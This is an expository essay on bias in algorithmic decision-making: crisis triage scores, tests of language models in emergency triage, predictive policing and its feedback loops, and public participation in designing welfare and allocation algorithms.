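Care management offers extra help over a long period, whereas triage in the narrow sense means deciding whom to treat first, or whom to treat at all when equipment or staff are short. In 2020, American states feared a shortage of ventilators and prepared rules called crisis standards of care. Many of these rules ranked patients partly by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. A higher total indicates a greater risk of death, so it lowered a patient's priority. Doctors designed SOFA to describe the course of organ failure in intensive care, not to ration treatment.

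SOFA measures how badly an organ is working but not how long it has been that way. Its kidney component usually relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A creatinine level of 2.5 milligrams per decilitre adds two points whether the patient has stable, long-term kidney disease or kidneys that began to fail that week. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so this component tended to lower their priority. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues compared SOFA scores with deaths in pre-pandemic hospital records and reported in 2021 that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of dying. Leaving out creatinine reduced the racial disparity in the score's errors.

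Disabled people could also get extra points for reasons unrelated to their chance of survival. SOFA assesses the nervous system with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy may score 11 out of 15, which adds two SOFA points. Under rules that gave the highest priority to SOFA totals below 6, those two points could move someone from the highest-priority group to the next.

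Some plans considered longer-term survival as well as survival in hospital, giving lower priority to people with illnesses likely to shorten their lives. Black Americans and many disabled people have shorter life expectancies on average, so predictions of years of life reflect earlier disadvantage more than predictions of survival to discharge do. A defender could reply that the rules aim to save as many years of life as possible. Whether triage should have that aim is a moral question that a more accurate score would not resolve.

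Disability organisations complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, and several states changed their rules. Under Alabama's 2010 plan, severe intellectual disability could count against giving someone a ventilator. In April 2020, the state agreed not to use those criteria. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines the same month to remove a list of impairments that lowered a patient's priority. Later that year, Tennessee and Utah adopted rules under which hospitals might need to adjust a scoring tool for a patient whose disability affected the result.

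These agreements mainly concerned disability and age, so they did not resolve the problem with creatinine. Because most American hospitals avoided formally rationing ventilators, it is hard to know how many patients the original rules would have harmed. But the complaints changed official policy before a shortage tested the rules.

### Language models in emergency triage

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models could help emergency departments prioritise patients. They often give a model the same case several times, changing only the description of the patient's race, sex, income or other background. If the recommendation changes, the description must have caused the change, provided the model's answers do not also vary at random.

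Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 cases that another language model had written. They presented each case without any background information and then with 23 different labels. Nine models answered four questions about each version, giving 432,000 responses. The table shows the average gap between the labelled and unlabelled versions, as a percentage of the full scale for each question:

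| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| How much testing does the patient need? | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Should the hospital admit the patient? | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2% | 25.0% |

The effects on triage itself were small. Across the models, patients labelled as Black, homeless or transgender were slightly more likely to be classified as urgent. The models also recommended more advanced tests for high-income patients than for low-income ones.

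The effects on mental health recommendations were much larger. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, but not when it gave no background. Two doctors saw no medical reason for an assessment. Most of the models also recommended an assessment when the patient was labelled "heterosexual", so part of the effect may come from mentioning sexuality at all. Comparing a minority label only with an unlabelled case can therefore exaggerate how differently a model treats minorities and majorities.

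The published version of the study was larger. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the medical school where much of the team works, says nine models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on 1,000 emergency cases, each tested with 32 patient backgrounds. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real. The main patterns were similar. The models again recommended more advanced tests for higher-income patients, and they recommended more mental health referrals for some groups than their condition justified.

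The problem persists in newer systems. *New model old risks* describes a similar test of GPT-5 on 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, the model recommended mental health screening in every case. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* examined OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature and is used daily by tens of thousands of American doctors. Its recommendations on triage, tests and treatment were consistent across groups, but it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no background.

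A difference between groups is not always a mistake. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed because they have nowhere to recover, and homelessness may be a good reason to ask about mental health. It is harder to think of a good reason why high-income patients should get more scans for the same symptoms.

### A test with real emergency cases

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked more closely at triage levels. They took the records of 205 real emergency patients, removed those with too little information, and created 12 versions of each remaining case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Seven language models assigned each of the 2,280 versions a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

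The largest differences did not follow the usual pattern of disadvantage in healthcare. GPT-4o mini treated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than white men by about two thirds of a level (an average of 2.38 versus 3.05). Lee and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to make models safer may have overcorrected for some groups, but did not test this.

Their summary overstates their results. They write that every model showed a significant bias, yet their statistical tests found none for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. They also describe white men as the lowest-priority group across all models, but this was true of only three of the seven, including one tie. The differences therefore depend heavily on the model, so a hospital cannot assume that one product's results apply to another.

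Asking a model to reason step by step often reduced the differences. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. Results from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still differed significantly by race. All seven models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products.

Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy on a set of Korean hospital cases. A model agreed with experts 52% of the time when given only the patient's details, and 72% when also given 40 similar past cases with their triage levels. Experts had reviewed the Korean triage levels afterwards, but the levels in the larger American dataset were nurses' initial decisions. A model trained on those decisions learns to predict what a nurse would decide, including any mistakes or prejudices, rather than how urgently the patient needs care. The researchers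 did not include the method that used past cases in their bias test, even though it was the most accurate overall.

### From test cases to patients

In all these experiments, researchers changed a few words in a written case and recorded the model's answer. They did not test whether real patients would wait longer. A nurse in a working emergency department might ignore the model's recommendation, or accept it without thinking because the department is full. The doctors in Obermeyer's study changed the outcome very little, but they were choosing people for a long-term programme, and nurses with a patient in front of them may behave differently.

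Evidence on AI triage in everyday use is scarce, especially outside hospitals. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of 22 studies. Nineteen took place in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care, and none used real patient data from routine practice. Few studies reported results separately by age, ethnicity, language or income.

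Online consultation requests to doctors in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, although not all of the systems that handle them use AI. Younger, richer and better-educated people use online consultations more, so a triage system trained on these requests may have less information about everyone else. People also describe symptoms differently, and a system may miss a heart problem if it does not recognise that "pressure in the chest" can mean angina.

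Alamoudi and colleagues call AI triage a sociotechnical system because its safety depends on staff, workloads and patients' trust as well as on the model's accuracy. They recommend testing it in ordinary practices and monitoring each group's results after it is introduced. For example, a health service could check what share of urgent cases the system recognises in each group, and review the model whenever two groups' shares differ by more than five percentage points.

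## Predictive policing: data shaped by earlier policing

Crime records can give a distorted picture of crime, just as hospital spending gave a distorted picture of illness. Crime records pose an added difficulty because the police produce part of the data. Where officers patrol affects which crimes they record, and predictive software uses those records to suggest where officers should patrol next. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from.

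### Places and people

Some predictive policing systems forecast where and when crime is likely, while others score individuals. The best-known place-based product was PredPol, which academics at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, reports that the software marked boxes 500 feet square, about the size of a city block, for officers to patrol during a particular shift.

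PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each box, it calculates:

predicted crime rate = background rate + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over past incidents

Here t is the time since an incident, θ is the average number of further crimes that one incident sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. A box with several recent burglaries therefore gets a high rate, which falls if nothing more happens. The software uses only the type, place and time of past incidents. The company argued that leaving out race and personal information protected civil rights.

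In 2012, Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List, which scored people. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the list. In late 2013, a police commander came to his home and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police.

Los Angeles used PredPol alongside a programme called Operation LASER, which targeted places and people. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), LASER originally gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. It added one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Two people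 with the same criminal record could therefore get different totals if officers had stopped one of them more often. Staff said a contact counted only if it concerned an incident with a gun, but none of the documents the department supplied defined the term.

When a forecast about a place is wrong, everyone there can face extra patrols for a shift, but a mistaken score affects a named person for as long as they stay on the list.

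### What a crime record measures

A crime enters police records if a resident reports it or an officer discovers it. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 60 in one and 40 in the other. The records then show 50% more burglary in the first district, even if the police treat both alike.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites federal figures showing that victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022. An earlier federal report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income ones. Unequal reporting can therefore make some neighbourhoods look relatively more dangerous than they are, even if officers are not prejudiced.

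Drug possession usually has no victim who calls the police, so records of it depend mainly on where officers look. Lum and Isaac argue that software trained on such records is "predicting future policing, not future crime". That description fits drug arrests better than burglaries, which residents usually discover themselves.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

To test their argument, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

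The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mainly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The survey showed roughly equal drug use in all these groups.

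In a further simulation, they assumed that officers sent to a targeted area would record 20% more crime there, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other areas grew. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise, but not how strong one would be in Oakland.

National survey answers may not match drug use in Oakland, and people may not use drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a human rights data group's reply to critics, says that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback would occur even if the first records were representative, because officers would then find more crime wherever the algorithm sent them.

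The bigger limitation is which crimes the software is used to predict. PredPol's makers said that police should not use it to predict drug offences, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Some police did so anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, The Markup counted nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences.

### A feedback loop with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple mathematical model. An urn contains one ball for every recorded incident in two districts, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and visits the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer is therefore more likely to visit the district with more recorded crime, and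 only visits can add to the record.

Suppose that the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, but a visit to either is equally likely to uncover a crime. The officer has a 60% chance of being sent to A, so the next discovery has a 60% chance of being there. After that discovery, the record holds 101 incidents, of which on average 60.6, or 60%, are in A. The same calculation applies after every later discovery, so A's expected share stays at 60%. The new data don't correct the initial imbalance, because the officer finds more crime in A only by going there more often.

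A's share of patrols will vary from city to city. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers. If the record starts with 60 and 40 incidents, A has only about a 2% chance of ending up with less than half of the patrols. If it starts with 6 and 4, A's average share is still 60%, but that chance rises to about 25%, because random early discoveries matter much more.

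The result changes if the districts have even slightly different crime rates. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With patrols at 60 to 40, A's share of the next discovery is:

(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.11) = 57.7%

That is less than A's current 60%, so A's share tends to fall, and it keeps falling at every later stage because B always produces slightly more discoveries per visit. Eventually all the patrols go to B, though B has only 52.4% of the crime.

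This could take a very long time. In the example, B would typically need thousands of discoveries to overcome A's head start, and by then crime rates would probably have changed. Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations in which old incidents gradually disappeared from the record, as they do from PredPol's. They compared the Oakland district with the most drug use with the district ranked second. The top district's correct share of patrols was 56.7%, but over 1,000 simulated days patrols moved there entirely.

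Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer visits. The table applies the model's equations to districts A and B, assuming that residents' reports accurately reflect crime:

| Chance of finding crime in A and B | What enters the record | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Discoveries only | 50% | 40% on average |
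| 10% and 10% | Discoveries and reports, equally weighted | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 11% | Discoveries only | 52.4% | 100% |
| 10% and 11% | Discoveries and reports, equally weighted | 52.4% | 53.6% |

With reports included, the initial imbalance eventually disappears, and the error caused by unequal crime rates shrinks to about one percentage point. The urn model's results are therefore much more worrying for drug possession than for burglary. But this improvement depends on accurate reporting. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

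### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the incidents that officers discover in each area, in proportion to how often they patrol that area. If 60% of patrols go to area A and 40% to area B, the software discards 60% of the discoveries in A and 40% of those in B.

Suppose A and B have equal crime rates and each visit has a 10% chance of a discovery. On an average day, A adds 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.024 incidents to the record, and B adds 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.6, which is the same. If B's chance is 11% instead, it adds 0.0264, which gives the correct ratio of 10 to 11. The record therefore moves towards the true crime rates whatever the starting numbers. The software keeps all incidents that residents report, since patrols did not produce them. A police department could make this correction without access to the product's code, because the correction only filters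 incoming data.

The correction assumes that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at its true rate. If officers in A search twice as many people as officers in B, they may record twice as much drug possession per visit, and the correction will not remove that difference. It cannot fix unequal reporting by residents either. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if these assumptions are wrong.

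To apply the correction, police also need to know where officers went and who first noticed each crime. Many departments could not or would not supply such data to journalists. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) notes that crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey, did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident. A department with only those reports could not make the correction.

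### The Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial compared PredPol's algorithm with police analysts on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or an analyst's, and they did not know which they had. Each map marked 20 boxes for officers to patrol when they had time.

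In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the two sets of days. The table combines their counts for the three divisions, with one division's figures adjusted for an unequal number of days. Each percentage is one group's share of arrests among the three groups they reported.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
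| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

They found no statistically significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more of it. Arrests per crime were lower in one division and not significantly different in the other two.

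This is useful evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests much more racially unequal than police analysts did. However, comparing whole divisions is a weak test, because about 94% of arrests on algorithm days happened outside the boxes. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher on algorithm days, but the numbers were small, so the difference could be real or due to chance.

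The trial also compared the algorithm only with existing practice, so if both maps sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the results could look the same. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. They had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest, which are far more common than arrests.

The trial also does not rule out a feedback loop. The two maps alternated at random within the same divisions, so any extra crime that officers recorded on algorithm days could later influence both the algorithm and the analysts. A better test would use the algorithm in some divisions and analysts in others for several years. The trial concerned burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues themselves thought there might be reason for pessimism if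 police used data on arrests or on crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

In the published version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and were directors. That is a reason to want independent replication, though anyone can check the main comparison using the published counts. The software's benefits are also uncertain. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm and by 3.5% with the analysts, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. In a separate randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, discussed in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a different predictive model produced no meaningful drop in property crime.

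### Predictions in 38 cities and counties

Outsiders could examine PredPol's output on a large scale only because the company left it on an unsecured server. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million predictions made for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. They compared the predictions with census data for small areas averaging about 1,600 people.

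In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the whole jurisdiction. In 27, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of low-income households. White residents made up a larger share of the least-targeted areas in 28 places. The software made 19 predictions a day for one part of Jacksonville, Texas, that had 1,810 residents. The company attributed this partly to the police setting up too many shifts.

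The pattern was widespread but not uniform. Across the 38 places, the typical correlation between an area's predictions and its Black population was only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. Ten places did not follow the general trend, some because predictions clustered around car parks in richer, whiter areas.

The analysis shows that the software directed more police attention to Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. PredPol's chief executive replied that some areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. Nobody had an independent count of crimes in those places, so the analysis cannot show how much of the difference reflected more crime.

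People also disagree about whether that attention is a burden or a service. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers had a modified version that reduced the gap but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and the chief executive said it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". His argument is reasonable if patrols prevent crime without much harm. But research on New York has linked intensive policing of crime hot spots to worse school results for Black boys.

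The predictions may have had little effect on policing. The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the departments that supplied arrest data. Police in Plainfield said they never used the software to direct patrols, and officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 locations it predicted, apparently by coincidence.

Because police had mostly ignored the predictions, Plainfield was a good place to check their accuracy. The Markup reported that fewer than 0.5% matched a crime of the right type, place and shift. This rate was bound to be low because the software made 80 predictions a day, while residents and officers recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in nearly ten months. Even if every crime had matched a prediction, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative, and The Markup put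 it at 34 of the 336, or 10%. An officer who followed the predictions would still have spent nearly all the time in places where nobody reported a predicted crime.

The company, by then renamed Geolitica, stopped operating at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes.

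### Campaigns in Los Angeles and Chicago

In Los Angeles, residents of patrolled neighborhoods opposed predictive policing, as did researchers. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report in May 2018 and requested an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The police commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, held a special meeting that July and ordered the review in August.

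In a March 2019 review, the Office of the Inspector General found that different police areas selected people for the LASER list inconsistently. Most people on the list had few or no actual contacts with officers, who often reported that they could not find them. The Office also found that officers generally spent little time in the places that LASER and PredPol marked, and it warned against drawing strong conclusions about whether either programme reduced crime.

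These findings support part of the campaigners' case. The selection process was unreliable and the benefits unproven, but the records did not show that the programmes regularly led to intensive policing. Residents, however, told a commission meeting that the programmes had exposed them to more frequent and violent confrontations with police, Courthouse News reported. UCLA graduate students asked the commissioners to reject the research behind PredPol, arguing that it was not objective.

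The department ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol a year later. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief attributed PredPol's end to budget cuts during the Covid-19 pandemic, while Hamid Khan of the coalition credited community organising. Both may have contributed, since the campaign had helped bring about a review that could not show PredPol worked, which made the software easier to cut.

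The month it dropped PredPol, the department announced a programme called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. In a letter that July, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) objected that the new programme would extend police surveillance.

Chicago's police also abandoned their list of people in 2019, after investigations had found the programme inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. In 2017 the *Chicago Sun-Times* had obtained the data and reported that 85% of those with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record.

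### One finding, six uses

In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago published a place-based algorithm that they had also used to study the police. When crime rose in richer neighbourhoods, arrests rose there and fell in poorer ones. The researchers thought that police with limited resources were favouring richer areas, and recommended allocating patrols according to need. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) reports interviews about the algorithm with 18 people, mostly in the Chicago area. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers, and five worked in or with the public sector. No police department was using the algorithm at the time.

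Ziosi and Pruss identified six ways in which the interviewees used evidence of bias:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Reform | Researchers and police officers wanted a better distribution of patrols |
| Reaffirm | A police officer argued that patrols simply followed the crime data |
| Reject | A community worker said that nobody should use the tool in any form |
| Reveal | Researchers and activists collected data on misconduct by the police |
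| Reframe | Community organisations blamed crime on segregation and lack of investment |
| Repair | Community organisers wanted to build healthy neighbourhoods instead of predicting crime |

The interviewees disagreed partly about what the evidence meant. The algorithm's developers thought poor neighbourhoods had too little policing. Many community workers thought policing itself caused harm there and that more patrols would make things worse. The officer who defended existing patrols said, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." More accurate arrest data would not settle this dispute, because the interviewees disagreed about what causes crime and whether police presence makes people safer.

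People's jobs did not fully determine their views. One of the tool's developers did not want police to use it directly to allocate patrols, and an officer who favoured more visible policing worried that software would keep colleagues at their desks. The sample was small and included only two police officers, and fewer than half of the interviewees knew the algorithm directly. The study is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each one is.

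Ziosi and Pruss conclude that responses to bias should centre on communities affected by imprisonment, and that doing so would leave no room for crime prediction tools. Their interviews support the first conclusion more than the second. A community worker told them that many older Black residents ask for more police because police are "the only tool they know". That may be true of some residents, but others may have considered the alternatives and still want more patrols. Staff at community organisations cannot speak for everyone in the neighbourhoods they serve.

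### The law

European law treats forecasts about people more strictly than forecasts about places. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows software that helps a human assess a person's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link the person to it. Because of the word "solely", it is arguable whether the ban covers systems such as LASER, in which analysts reviewed each person's record before adding them to a list. Systems that assess someone's risk of offending but fall outside the ban are classed as high-risk, which carries duties on data quality and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties.

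According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not generally cover place-based forecasts like PredPol's. An EU police force could therefore still create the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues described by using software that ranks streets rather than people.

Britain has no equivalent ban. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 UK police forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had used systems that assess individuals. That August, the government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The Equality Act 2010 requires police forces to consider how their policies affect different racial groups. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check properly whether its software was biased. The same reasoning could apply to crime prediction software, but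 it would require forces to investigate bias, not to stop using the software.

The United States has no federal law that specifically bans predictive policing, but Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned it in 2020, and Oakland later did the same. Constitutional limits apply mainly to what officers do with a prediction. Los Angeles police warned in their bulletins about people on the LASER list that being on it was not enough to justify a stop. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people whom the sheriff's office expected to offend, at least a tenth of whom were minors. The office settled a lawsuit in 2024 and admitted violating residents' constitutional rights.

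Place-based systems have become harder to challenge for their unequal effects. In December 2025 the US Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding, which include many police departments. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but The Markup's figures on whom the predictions affected are not evidence that anybody intended the result.

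## When affected people take part: evidence and the Amsterdam welfare case

Residents of Los Angeles challenged predictive policing after officers had used it for several years. A public body could instead involve the people its algorithm will affect before it starts using the system. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey gave a reason for hearing from such people. A deal between two parties often affects others who took no part in it. Dewey called these people a public when the indirect effects on them are serious enough to need regular supervision. If a city pays developers to score welfare applications, for example, the applicants are part of the public affected by that deal.

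Dewey thought that these people know things experts do not. He compared them to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to repair it. But his definition does not settle who should have the final say, because taxpayers also bear the consequences of welfare decisions and may want stricter checks than applicants do.

### Which fairness measure do people prefer?

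Early studies asked members of the public with no personal stake what they considered fair. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people with their race, sex and actual outcome, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Workers said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, software chose the next test to identify as quickly as possible which of four fairness measures best matched the worker's choices, so nobody needed more than 20 tests.

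Statistical parity was the best match for 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected people to care more about equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. But statistical parity is the easiest of the four measures to apply, because a worker can count the predictions and ignore what actually happened. When the researchers calculated and displayed all four measures, statistical parity was still the best match for 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but for only nine of 20 in the cancer scenario. The paper describes both results as majorities, which is wrong for cancer because nine of 20 is less than half.

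*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies of this kind assume people are good judges of what is fair. A survey can show an organisation that needs people's trust which fairness measure they would tolerate, but a popular measure can still be unjust. Even the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argues for choosing measures democratically, asks for more than a count of people's first reactions.

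Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) sought more considered judgements in *I think this is fair*. They worked with people who had no training in AI, spending nearly two hours with each of them examining a credit-rating model. Participants chose which characteristics to protect, picked a fairness measure for each one, and set the largest gap they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants because the other four thought about fairness in terms of what information the model should use, which the study was not designed to assess.

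Participants protected six characteristics on average. Sex and being a foreign worker were the most common choices, at 21 people each, but 15 people also chose whether an applicant had given a telephone number, which discrimination law does not cover. Their favourite measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires a model's output to stay the same when only one characteristic of a person changes. Nobody chose statistical parity. Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different characteristics, whereas developers often apply one measure throughout. For the most common choices, participants accepted average gaps of only about 3% to 6%, while developers often allow 10% and an American legal benchmark is 20%.

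The contrast with the 2019 study probably stems largely from how the researchers asked people about fairness. Srivastava and colleagues inferred preferences from comparisons and included no measure of fairness to individuals. Luo and colleagues explained the strengths and weaknesses of eight measures and let people invent their own. Luo and colleagues' participants were also mostly young graduates, and they did not have to show that any model could meet all their demands at once. The two studies give developers good reason to doubt that their usual measure matches what people want, but do not identify a measure that the public prefers.

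### What welfare claimants think of AI

Benefit claimants have more at stake than other people and seem to like welfare algorithms less. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first survey, 987 Americans were asked whether they would prefer a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim or an AI system that would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

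On average, participants accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to save a week. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, scoring an average of 5.9 points lower on the scale. The researchers asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points.

A British survey of 1,462 people, about half of them claiming Universal Credit, offered money for accurate guesses about the other group's acceptance of AI. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed benefits in the past were not clearly more accurate. Telling people that rejected claimants could ask for redress made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. Even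 when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, people slightly preferred the public servant.

A difference of six points out of 100 is small, and many claimants and non-claimants agree. But claimants made up only a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average is about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. An agency that followed national opinion would therefore mostly be following people who do not depend on its decisions. According to the Max Planck Society's press release about the surveys, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the researchers want agencies to involve vulnerable groups directly in developing these systems.

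### Consultation without a right to refuse

Involving people does not necessarily give them power. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look more legitimate than it is. They noted that some cities require workshops with residents before approving a building project, but that experts may hold the workshop and then ignore what residents say. They recommended long-term partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubted that companies could easily manage this.

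*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for the criticism. It examined 80 research papers about AI projects that involved users or affected people. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its results. Only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its features or thresholds, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's purpose. None let them rule out AI. One researcher admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing.

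The last finding partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose their sample. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed projects that participants had stopped at the start. The criticism has more direct support from their 12 interviews with researchers, who said that managers, funders and deadlines often left only the details of a system open to discussion.

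The pattern is older than AI. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s asked users to help design office technology, which improved the products but was unlikely to give the users more power. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that consultation can even do harm, since people may grow tired of giving advice that changes nothing.

### An algorithm whose users vote

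Defenders of participation can point to projects that shared real decisions with affected people. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff often picked convenient destinations, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend destinations, which meant deciding how far volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

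The project began with 23 participants, including staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the organisations that received food. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the researchers trained a model to imitate that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then choose whichever reflected their views better, the model or the rules. Fifteen of the 23 completed every session.

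These personal models each rank the possible destinations for a donation. The rankings count as votes under the Borda rule, which gives a destination one point for every other destination ranked below it. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and *WeBuildAI* gives the average weights as 46% for the charity's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors.

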